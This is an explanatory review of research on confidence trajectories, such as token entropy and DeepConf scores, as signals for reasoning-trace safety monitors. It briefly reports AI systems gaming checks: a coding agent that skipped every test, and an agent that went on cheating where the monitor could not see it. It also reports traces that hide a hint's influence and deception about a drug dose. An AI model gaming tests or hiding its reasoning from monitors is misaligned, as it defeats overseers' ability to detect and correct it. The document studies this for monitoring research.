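# Confidence trajectories over a reasoning trace as a signal for safety monitors

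## What a confidence trajectory is and what a monitor would use it for

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of words, and researchers can measure how certain the model is at any point along it. A confidence trajectory is the ordered series of these measurements across one trace, and its last value is the final confidence. Researchers study whether the trajectory provides information that the final confidence alone does not. A model that was sure from the start may differ, in ways that matter for safety, from one that became sure late or changed course on the way.

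### How a model produces a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "17 times 3 is", it might give "51" a probability of 0.92 and "54" a probability of 0.03, and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A trace of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 of these steps, and the answer is generated the same way. For a prompt x and an output y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole output is the product P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …, with one factor for each step.

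In each round, the network passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The last layer's hidden states determine the next-token probabilities, but hidden states can contain much more information than predicting the next token requires. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to extract some of that information.

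The trace also serves as the model's working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading systems, information can travel from a late layer back to an early one only through the tokens the model writes. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps therefore has to pass through the trace. Because the text already written can change what the model computes next, it makes sense to measure certainty after each prefix (the opening part of a trace, up to some point).

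### What a monitor does with a trace

Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace along with other relevant information and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. A person or another program can then block the response, replace it with a safer action, or look more closely. The monitor is now commonly another language model, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It may see the agent's actions, its trace, or both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) gives the purpose as catching mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

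Reward hacking is a kind of misbehaviour in which a model obtains a high reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes coding agents told to make a project's tests pass. One wrote a function that skipped every test, and it stated this plan openly in its reasoning trace. A text monitor built on GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read traces as well as actions.

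Deception is harder to define. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as deceptive when it systematically misleads in service of some objective other than informing the user truthfully. This excludes ordinary errors, such as miscalculating a drug dose, but includes a case where a model works out the right dose in its trace and then reports a different one to protect a manufacturer's sales.

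A monitor can't rely on reading the trace alone, because the trace can leave out what drove the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added a line to multiple-choice questions stating that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a trace that never acknowledged the hint as a reason, so a text monitor would find nothing to flag.

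Training can make the omissions worse. When OpenAI penalised an agent for traces that the monitor flagged, the agent cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. In AISI tests that the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The previous best among the tested models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

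A monitor can use more than text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists neural activations, which include hidden states, among the things a monitor could observe. Measures of certainty come from those activations or from the token probabilities, so they can be used even when the trace contains no admission. Using them does require a clear idea of what the certainty is about.

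### Four things that go by the name of confidence

Certainty about the next token is the easiest kind to obtain, since the model already computes the probabilities. Certainty is high when one token has nearly all the probability. Much of the variation in this certainty is unrelated to the problem the model is solving. A model may split the probability between "so" and "therefore" when either word would do, and give nearly all of it to the next word of a stock phrase in the middle of a bad argument.

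A model's certainty about its eventual answer is a different measurement from its certainty about the next token. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by running the model a second time at each step, with the eventual answer as the target instead of the next token. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a simple version for multiple-choice questions. They split the trace into steps, stop after step i, instruct the model to answer from its reasoning so far, and record the probability cᵢ that it gives to the option it eventually chose. The trajectory is c₀, c₁, …, c_N, where c₀ is measured before any reasoning and c_N after all of it.

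Neither of these is the probability that the answer is correct, which depends on the world as well as on the model. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, warn that answer tokens can be highly likely even after the reasoning before them has gone wrong. In their results, Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a small open model, got 81% of a set of hard arithmetic word problems right. The average gap between its answer-token confidence and its accuracy was 0.190, exactly the share it got wrong, presumably because the answer tokens had a probability close to 1 nearly every time, right or wrong. Similarly, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the certainty of a model that handles images and text about its eventual answer grew at much the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

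Reported belief is what the model states when asked how likely its answer is to be true. This statement is itself model output, and Asad and colleagues note that such reports do not establish an internal belief. They can also differ widely from the other measures. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same items.

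Of the four, only the probability of being correct directly concerns error. The others may be evidence about error, but how good that evidence is must be measured empirically. None of them directly concerns honesty, since an honest model can be certain and wrong, and a deceptive model can produce a falsehood with token probabilities near 1 because its situation makes that text likely. Deception is a mismatch between what the model has worked out and what it tells the user, so a number that describes only one of these cannot show it. Asad and colleagues also note that a single self-reported score may combine how true the model rates an answer with how firmly it would defend it.

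### Three traces that end at 0.95

Take three imaginary traces for the same multiple-choice question, and measure certainty about the eventual answer at four evenly spaced points.

| Trace | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual climb | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Early commitment | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Reversal | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

One would hope to see the gradual climb if the written steps were helping the model reach its answer, and some evidence links it to correct answers. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) divided traces for the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, into ten segments and found that confidence rose more over correct traces than over wrong ones. However, that study tracked confidence in individual tokens, and the confidence of the image-and-text model described above rose just as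 steadily when its answers were wrong.

With early commitment, confidence changes by only 0.05 across three quarters of the text. Such a flat curve may mean that the trace is justifying an answer the model already had, perhaps because of a hint in the prompt or a loophole, but an easy question produces the same curve. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw flat trajectories in ordinary chat models on most of their tasks, with more movement on a set of graduate-level science questions. They also saw them in reasoning models that acknowledged using a planted hint in their traces. In some models trained on the traces of a stronger reasoner, confidence in the hinted option rose even though the trace didn't mention the hint. A monitor can therefore treat a flat curve as a reason to inspect the trace, but it can't rule out a problem just because the curve rises.

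The reversal is useful mostly because it shows a reviewer which part of the trace to read. The model's confidence fell by more than half between the halfway and three-quarter marks. That stretch may contain a check that caught and fixed a mistake, or just as easily an objection that goes unanswered in the later text.

Final confidence is 0.95 in all three cases, so no threshold on it can separate them. The average over the whole series distinguishes only early commitment, at 0.93, because it is 0.625 for both the climb and the reversal. Adding up the size of every change, regardless of direction, separates all three cases, giving 0.05 for early commitment, 0.65 for the climb and 1.55 for the reversal. A trajectory's shape consists of properties like this one, which the final value does not determine.

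The last value in a confidence trajectory tends to be high simply because the model has just chosen the answer being measured. The final answer is not known until the trace ends, so a monitor that has to act before then must track whichever answer currently has the highest confidence, and the curve may then look different.

### What would count as success

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a monitor gives each trace a suspicion score to pick out wrong answers. Two traces with wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.4, and three with right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a wrong-answer trace and a right-answer trace. The wrong-answer trace scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is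 5/6, or about 0.83.

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among all answers with a confidence of 0.95, about 95 in 100 should be right. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident by 25 points. Calibration is independent of the ranking that AUROC measures. Halving every suspicion score doesn't change the AUROC but ruins any calibration the scores had. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, yet its AUROC is 0.5.

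To show that shape matters, a shape score needs more than a good AUROC. It has to beat the final value of the same signal on the same traces. Comparing the shape of a probe's readings with a final token probability would not show whether a gain came from tracking the signal over time or from using a better signal. The score must also beat trace length, since wrong answers often come from longer traces. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that output length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark.

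The last rival explanation for a high AUROC is the difficulty of the problem. If nine of ten attempts at an easy problem are right and nine of ten attempts at a hard problem are wrong, a score that marks every attempt at the hard problem as suspicious has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty traces. Within either problem, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

Real data behave much like this. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examined 192,315 attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems, and predicted whether each attempt succeeded using only the success or failure of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This predictor scored 0.873 without reading the trace. Papers that apply probes to hidden states report scores between 0.79 and 0.95.

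The remedy is to compare only traces that answer the same question, which gives a within-problem AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) did this for the logit gap, a measure of token certainty. The logit gap ranked the correct trace above the incorrect one 80.1% of the time when the two answered different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they answered the same question. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of the total, so the usual pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflected the weaker within-problem result.

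A monitor can use difficulty to predict errors, because hard questions produce more of them, but it could estimate difficulty from the question alone, without the trajectory. The same problem applies to reward hacking. Some tasks have an easy loophole and others have none, so a score can appear to detect cheating when it only identifies tasks where cheating is possible.

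## How token entropy rises and falls along a trace

The cheapest confidence trajectory to record uses only the next-token probabilities. Token entropy turns each set of them into a single number, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. At position t in the trace it is

H_t = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …),

with one term for every token in the vocabulary. Take two positions where only four tokens have any real chance.

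| Position | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of "17 × 3 = 51" | "1" 0.97, three other digits 0.01 each | 0.17 |
| First word of a new step | "So" 0.40, "But" 0.30, "Wait" 0.20, "Therefore" 0.10 | 1.28 |

At the first position, the likely digit contributes 0.03 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.046. At the second, the four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. The maximum entropy for four tokens is 1.39, when they are all equally likely. An even choice between two tokens gives 0.69.

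Entropy is computed from the whole distribution, so it doesn't depend on which token the sampler then picks. If the sampler drew one of the 1% digits, the trace would contain a wrong number, but the entropy at that position would still be 0.17.

### A few tokens carry nearly all the entropy

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the small model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Just over half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, which means the most likely token had a probability above 99.8%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a coin toss.

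*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same imbalance in a much larger sample of 45.9 million tokens. The tokens came from seven datasets and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total entropy.

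Most text is easy to predict from what comes just before it. The lowest-entropy tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions, where spelling or syntax leaves little choice.

Average entropy depends on how many tokens are uncertain as well as how uncertain each one is. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in a passage have an entropy of 1.2 and the rest have zero. The average is 0.24. If the uncertain share grows to three tenths, the average rises by half, to 0.36, even though each uncertain token still has an entropy of 1.2. Guan and colleagues therefore treat average entropy as a "soft count" of the uncertain tokens. Their method cuts a trace short when the average over a recent window rises well above the average for the trace so far.

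Padding a trace also shifts its average scores. *U-Space* (2026) kept a question and its answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning between them with the filler "1, 2, 3, …". Average scores, including entropy, drifted towards the filler's value, so dividing by length doesn't make a score independent of length.

### What the uncertain tokens are

The frequent tokens with the highest average entropy in Wang and colleagues' sample were mostly connectives, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "since", along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". The reasoning can branch at these tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forks.

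To test whether uncertainty at the forks is useful, the researchers varied the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672. Raising the temperature flattens the next-token probabilities, and lowering it sharpens them. Lowering it at the forks hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave far better results than raising it elsewhere, which could reduce the output to nonsense. If high entropy mostly marked mistakes in the making, pushing the model towards its likeliest token at those points should have helped.

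*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) takes the opposite view, that low-confidence positions amplify errors, especially in smaller models. It found that tokens ranked below the top one were less often correct, and that performance fell when the sampler picked unlikely tokens. Both views are probably partly right. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) sorted common low-probability tokens into two groups, interchangeable openers such as "Okay" and "Alright" and words that show real confusion, such as "messed" and "misunderstood". A monitor cannot tell from entropy alone which group a token belongs to.

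*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) directly compared hesitation in right and wrong traces. The study sampled 16 traces per problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and analysed the problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. It measured token confidence, which is closely related to entropy and is high when the model puts most of the probability on one token. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, confidence fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average at words like "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape whether the final answer was right or wrong.

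These words did appear more often in wrong traces. On MATH500, wrong traces had 6.7 per thousand tokens and right ones had 5.8. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the rates were 7.7 and 6.9. Length and difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap, because the comparison used rates and included only problems with both right and wrong traces. But the gap is small, and on MATH500 its 95% interval extends to zero. Case studies of Qwen3-8B in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggest that such words may instead be more common in correct traces.

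Entropy is also a poor guide to which parts of a trace hold the content the answer needs. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shortened traces by keeping the highest-entropy sentences, the lowest-entropy sentences or a random selection, then had six models answer from what was left. Neither entropy rule reliably beat random selection. With half or more of a gpt-oss-20b trace removed on AIME 2025, random selection preserved 78–90% of the full trace's performance, compared with 60–89% for high-entropy sentences and 40–79% for low-entropy ones. High-entropy forks may steer the reasoning, but much of the working is elsewhere, and in mathematics a good deal of it is in the numbers, which tend to have low entropy.

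### Entropy where the reasoning first fails

Harmless forks are common, but entropy can still be higher than usual at a mistake. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports higher entropy at the key error positions in seven tasks with many reasoning steps.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy before and after the point of failure in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They collected traces from the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on AMC and AIME competition problems and split them into segments at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked a segment invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the right final answer. A failure onset is an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one. More than 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace.

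The researchers averaged token entropy within each segment, which removes much of the noise from word choice. (*ETR* (2026), which trains models with a reward for falling entropy, got lower accuracy from a token-by-token version and attributed this to such noise.) Segment entropy spiked at the onset relative to the surrounding segments. It was also higher in invalid segments overall (p < 0.001) and stayed elevated in later invalid segments. The study reports no effect size for either difference.

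The spike is more trustworthy than the overall difference. It stands out against neighbouring segments of the same trace, so the difficulty of the problem cannot explain it. The overall difference pools segments from many problems, and hard problems may have both more errors and higher entropy throughout. Averaging within segments controls for segment length in both comparisons. Evaluating the spike as a signal for a monitor would also require counting the valid segments that spike just as sharply, because each would be a false alarm.

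The claim that entropy stays raised also needs qualifying, because 43.5% of the failed traces had only one invalid segment and so no later invalid segments in which entropy could stay high. The rest of the trace could be coherent reasoning from a false premise.

Some of these failures do look like a wrong turn at a fork. When Zhu and colleagues restarted failed traces from the last valid segment and sampled new continuations, more than 20% of the traces had at least one continuation that reached the right answer. If the first token of a new segment has unusually high entropy for that trace, their method, GUARD, generates three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy.

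A spike may be more informative when entropy is also unstable around it. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at 15-token windows in Qwen3-8B's work on mathematics and science tasks. Root errors, which don't stem from an earlier error, were most frequent where both entropy and its variance were high. The pattern held for windows of 10 to 20 tokens, but this comparison also pools different problems.

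### Scoring the whole trajectory

A monitor could also add up the instability across a trace. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts large rises in entropy over a short window and positions where entropy is well above its lowest value so far. The EDIS score is the average of the two counts, multiplied by one plus the variance of the entropy. On 26,356 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to problems from four mathematics benchmarks, the score reached an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy.

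A simpler count of jumps larger than 0.7 between adjacent tokens gave 82.0 per wrong solution and 49.3 per right one. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct the figures were 133.8 and 36.9. In both models the difference was about one standard deviation.

None of these counts is divided by the length of the trace, and the count of the second kind of event is especially sensitive to length. So many tokens have almost no entropy that the lowest value so far will usually be close to zero within a few tokens. From then on, the count includes nearly every high-entropy token, so a long trace with an ordinary share of connectives would score as unstable.

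The AUROC also mixes easy and hard problems, but another test in the paper compares answers to the same problem. For each problem, the researchers generated up to 128 answers with the same small model and kept the eight with the lowest EDIS, which raised average accuracy from 29.9% to 54.5%. Problem difficulty can't explain this gain, but it could still be due to answer length. Mean entropy, the baseline that EDIS beat, is a per-token average, so it doesn't benefit directly from length in the same way.

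Grünefeld and colleagues used features that do not grow with length in this way: the average uncertainty early, midway and late in the trace, the slope of the trajectory, and how closely it follows a straight line. In five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, most measures of uncertainty were higher throughout wrong traces and fell less steeply. The AUROC of a classifier using these features was up to 0.807 on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.799 for one model to about chance for another.

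The study generated only one trace per problem, so it can't compare attempts at the same problem. Using only the first 300 tokens, its classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. That may mean errors show up early, as they did in the failure-onset study, but a classifier that had only learned to detect question difficulty would produce much the same result.

### Falling entropy as a training reward

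If entropy falls over the course of correct reasoning, a developer could try rewarding that fall. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the running mean of entropy, the average over all tokens so far. On AIME 2024 problems, this mean fell in correct traces after an exploratory opening but stayed high in incorrect ones. The researchers drew 16 random samples from all the attempts, split each sample by outcome and averaged the curves. The correct curve therefore draws more heavily on easier problems than the incorrect curve does. The only comparison within a single problem is a plot of two attempts, and the paper gives no effect size for either plot.

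The reward counts falls in entropy from one token to the next. Each token earns

r_t = max(H_{t−1} − H_t − 0.01, 0),

so small wobbles and all rises earn nothing. The sum of these values, divided by the logarithm of the trace's length plus one, is the Entropy Relief Reward, or ERR. A correct answer receives 1 + 0.3 × ERR, up to a maximum of 1.5. A wrong answer receives 0.1 however its entropy behaves, and an unreadable one receives 0.

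Suppose five tokens have entropies of 1.28, 0.17, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.02. The three falls contribute 1.10, 0.11 and 0.87, for a total of 2.08. Dividing by ln 6 gives an ERR of 1.16, and the reward for a correct answer is 1.35.

ERR+ first trains a model with this reward, then uses a second phase that favours correct answers that are shorter than other attempts at the same problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model trained this way averaged 68.4% accuracy over five benchmarks and used 5,450 tokens per response. Standard training that rewarded only correctness reached 64.2% with 7,240 tokens. Those figures come from the best of four runs, and the mean for ERR+ was 66.1%. The entropy phase alone gave 66.8% and the length phase alone 62.9%.

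The falls in entropy probably did not cause the gain. Before training, the model's GSM8K traces already had 6.5 large drops per 100 tokens, each greater than 0.5, and responses averaged 2,076 tokens. The drops in a response of that length add up to at least 67, and about 13 is enough to reach the maximum reward. If the training code follows the published formula, a typical correct trace would have earned the full 1.5 from the start, and the reward could hardly have favoured one correct trace over another.

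The paper also checks whether the model learned to raise its entropy just to lower it again, which matters to any monitor that would rely on the same signal. It reports that total rises and total falls stayed about equal, but this is true of nearly any long trajectory because the two totals differ only by the difference between the first and last values. Changes of direction fell from about 1,013 per trace under standard training to 610 under ERR+, but responses shortened by a similar proportion, so the rate per token barely changed.

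The findings of Jiang, Wang and colleagues also conflict with those of EDIS. They say that correct traces have more frequent and larger drops in entropy, while the EDIS study found more jumps in wrong traces. Over a long trace, every large drop must follow a rise, so the two patterns are hard to reconcile as general rules. Differences in length or in the mix of problems might explain either result, and neither study separates out these effects.

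### Mistakes that leave no spike

A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.3 each. After another step, the correct answer has a probability of 0.1, and the wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.1. The entropy over the answers has dropped from 1.09 to 0.64 nats, even though the model is now less likely to answer correctly.

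Falling uncertainty is a good sign if the steps that reduce entropy over the answers also raise the probability of the true answer on average. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* and test it on sixteen open models and four benchmarks. It did not hold reliably in base models, which are trained only to predict text. The link between falling entropy and the true answer generally grew stronger with later training, but it could weaken on tasks that were too hard for the model, where a monitor would most need it.

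*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) measured token entropy in two larger, more recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, as they answered competition mathematics and expert-level questions, both alone and as agents with tools. Some long traces had low average entropy but still ended in a wrong answer. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its output, in both successful and failed runs.

Individual tokens can also be wrong when their entropy is low. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that some low-entropy tokens in responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B were overconfident hallucinations. In mathematics, a number carried over from an earlier mistake may be as predictable as a correct one, since it follows directly from the text above it.

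Confident mistakes don't always come from missing knowledge, either. *HACK* (2025) looked for cases where a model answered a plain question correctly but gave a false answer with high certainty when the prompt was slightly different and more natural. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some such errors consistently recur across settings, so they are not just unlucky samples. Both studies tested question answering, not long reasoning traces. If the same kind of error occurs inside a trace, there is no entropy spike to trigger GUARD. Even when something else triggers it, its preference for the lowest-entropy continuation can favour a confident error over a hesitant correction.

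## Scores built from token confidence, and the problem of trace length

Counts of entropy spikes grow with the length of a trace, so they may predict errors only because wrong answers tend to come from longer traces. Averaged scores can also depend on length, even though an average doesn't automatically grow as tokens are added. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, a popular method that averages the model's certainty over long windows of the trace. This windowed score has been checked directly in only one small model, where it was mostly a measure of length.

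### How DeepConf scores a trace

DeepConf starts from token confidence, which uses the probabilities of the 20 likeliest next tokens:

C_t = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₂₀) / 20.

When one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so the score is high. Like entropy, the score doesn't depend on which token the sampler picks. In the examples below, the other 19 tokens share the remaining probability equally.

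| Probability of the top token | Token confidence | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.49 | 2.17 |
| 0.99 | 7.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 11.55 | 0.001 |

The last two rows have almost the same entropy, but their token confidence differs more than that of the first two. About half the tokens in a trace can be as predictable as those in the last two rows. The model's exact degree of certainty at these easy positions therefore has a large effect on average token confidence but barely affects average entropy.

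Fu and colleagues argue that an average over the whole trace can hide a local breakdown, such as a passage full of "wait" and "think again". At each position, DeepConf averages the last 2,048 token confidences. It then scores the trace by the lowest of these averages, called the lowest group confidence. Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens has a token confidence of 12 everywhere except in a 500-token passage, where it drops to 6. The average over the whole trace is 11.7. The lowest group confidence is about 10.5, because the worst window contains the entire weak passage. The passage therefore lowers this score nearly five times as much as it lowers the whole-trace average.

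The method also has a score called tail confidence, the average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. This is the final value of the moving-average trajectory, whereas the lowest group confidence depends on the trajectory's shape.

### Dropping weak traces and stopping them early

DeepConf uses these scores to improve majority voting, in which a model answers the same problem many times and the most common answer wins. The offline version runs every trace to the end, keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and weights each remaining vote by its trace's confidence. All the traces answer the same problem, so problem difficulty can't explain any gain over a plain vote.

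Fu and colleagues tested five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics, with 512 traces per problem. Their best-known result is for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, where voting among the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence was 99.9% accurate, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote and 91.8% for a single trace. The average gains across all 23 model-benchmark pairs were smaller.

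| How the votes count | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 83.0% |
| All traces, weighted by average confidence | 83.0% |
| Top 10% by confidence in the first tenth of the trace | 81.9% |
| Top 10% by average confidence | 83.9% |
| Top 10% by lowest group confidence | 84.4% |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 84.5% |

Weighting the votes made no difference by itself, and the gain came from dropping traces. Althoubi also found that none of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark significantly beat the plain vote, though that study used only eight traces per problem and did not test dropping any.

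In the table, the low point of the trajectory (lowest group confidence) does half a point better than the average over the whole trace, but no better than the end of the trajectory (tail confidence).

Dropping traces can also lower accuracy. Scoring traces by their lowest group confidence and applying the 10% rule raised accuracy in 12 of 20 pairings of a model with a mathematics contest and lowered it in the other eight, by as much as 4.7 points. Where accuracy fell, the most confident traces had converged on a wrong answer.

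The online version of DeepConf stops weak traces early. For each problem, it runs 16 warm-up traces to the end and sets a threshold from their lowest group confidences. Under the strict setting, only the top tenth of the warm-up traces would pass. Each new trace stops as soon as its moving average falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the vote weight, or after 512 traces. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the strict setting used 84.7% fewer tokens than a plain vote and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the plain vote.

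The 95% agreement rule accounts for part of these token savings, and a version of it would work without measuring confidence. When Qwen3-32B answered AIME 2024 problems, stopping weak traces saved about 30% of the tokens, and adding the agreement rule raised the saving to 67%.

The main baseline throughout was the plain vote, and a comparison with it can't show whether keeping the shortest traces would have worked just as well.

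### Length alone predicts errors

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) ranked answers by the length of the trace, treating short traces as confident. Across ten question-answering datasets, the average AUROC of length was within two or three points of that of the confidence the models stated when asked. Measuring length doesn't require access to token probabilities or a change to the prompt.

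Length is also hard to separate from hesitation. In two reasoning models, trace length had a median rank correlation of more than 0.8 with the number of high-entropy words. For one of them, OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, and counting a single word, usually "maybe", reached 0.724, though the researchers chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results. Althoubi tested whether such counts add information beyond length. In Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH500 problems, a count of words like "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part that length could predict.

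It is only partly clear why wrong traces run longer. Hard questions need more steps and also produce more errors, but this doesn't seem to be the full explanation. When Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics questions by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, length still predicted errors better than chance within each group. However, questions with the same rating can still differ in difficulty.

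Another possible cause of the link between length and wrong answers is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that divides each answer's contribution to training by its length. A long wrong answer then incurs a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could teach a model to make its wrong answers longer. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with this division and another without it. The average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after standard GRPO and 0.591 after the version without the division, so the division can't be the main cause.

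Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes informative only after training for reasoning. Althoubi instead found it about equally informative with or without that training, with average AUROCs on MATH500 of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for others. The type of question may explain the conflict. In Althoubi's data, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what Devic and colleagues used. Length also transferred poorly, with its AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220 when Althoubi moved from MATH500 to the other benchmarks.

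### DeepConf's score with length removed

Mallappa made the comparison that the DeepConf experiments lacked, using 8,000 traces from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model produced 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K.

Mallappa counted traces that reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer as wrong when computing accuracy, but left them out of the AUROC because reaching the limit is an obvious sign of failure. The within-problem AUROC requires problems with both right and wrong answers, and only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both.

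Mallappa computed a length-removed AUROC to measure what a score adds beyond trace length. Mallappa first subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the trace length, then fitted one straight line across all the problems to predict the score from the length. The AUROC uses only the part of the score that the line doesn't predict. Suppose the line falls by 0.8 for each unit of log length. A trace twice as long as usual for its problem should then score 0.55 below the problem's average. If it actually scores 0.60 below, only the extra 0.05 counts against it.

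| Score | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Trained classifier on fluctuation speeds | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

On MATH500, ranking by length beat DeepConf's score by 0.130 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.257). On GSM8K the two were about equal. With length removed, DeepConf's score was no better than chance on either benchmark, and neither was the average confidence of the whole trace. The interval for the length-removed MATH500 result is wide (0.372 to 0.607), so a modest signal could remain there. The GSM8K interval is narrower (0.463 to 0.575).

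Removing the effect of trace length may also remove some real information about hesitation, because a struggling model may both hesitate and write more. But a monitor can always count tokens, so in practice the confidence score is useful only for what it adds to that count, and in this experiment it added nothing measurable.

### Why the lowest average falls as a trace grows

The lowest value in a sequence can only stay the same or fall as the sequence gets longer. The coldest January in a century of records is usually colder than the coldest January in any one decade, even if the climate hasn't changed. Likewise, a longer trace gives the moving average more chances to reach a low value.

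Averaging over 2,048 tokens reduces this effect less than it would if each token's confidence were independent of its neighbours', because confidence drifts slowly. A run of low values can fill much of a window, leaving few high values to offset it. If the values were independent, averaging would shrink the random variation by a factor of √2048, or about 45, and the lowest window would be much like any other.

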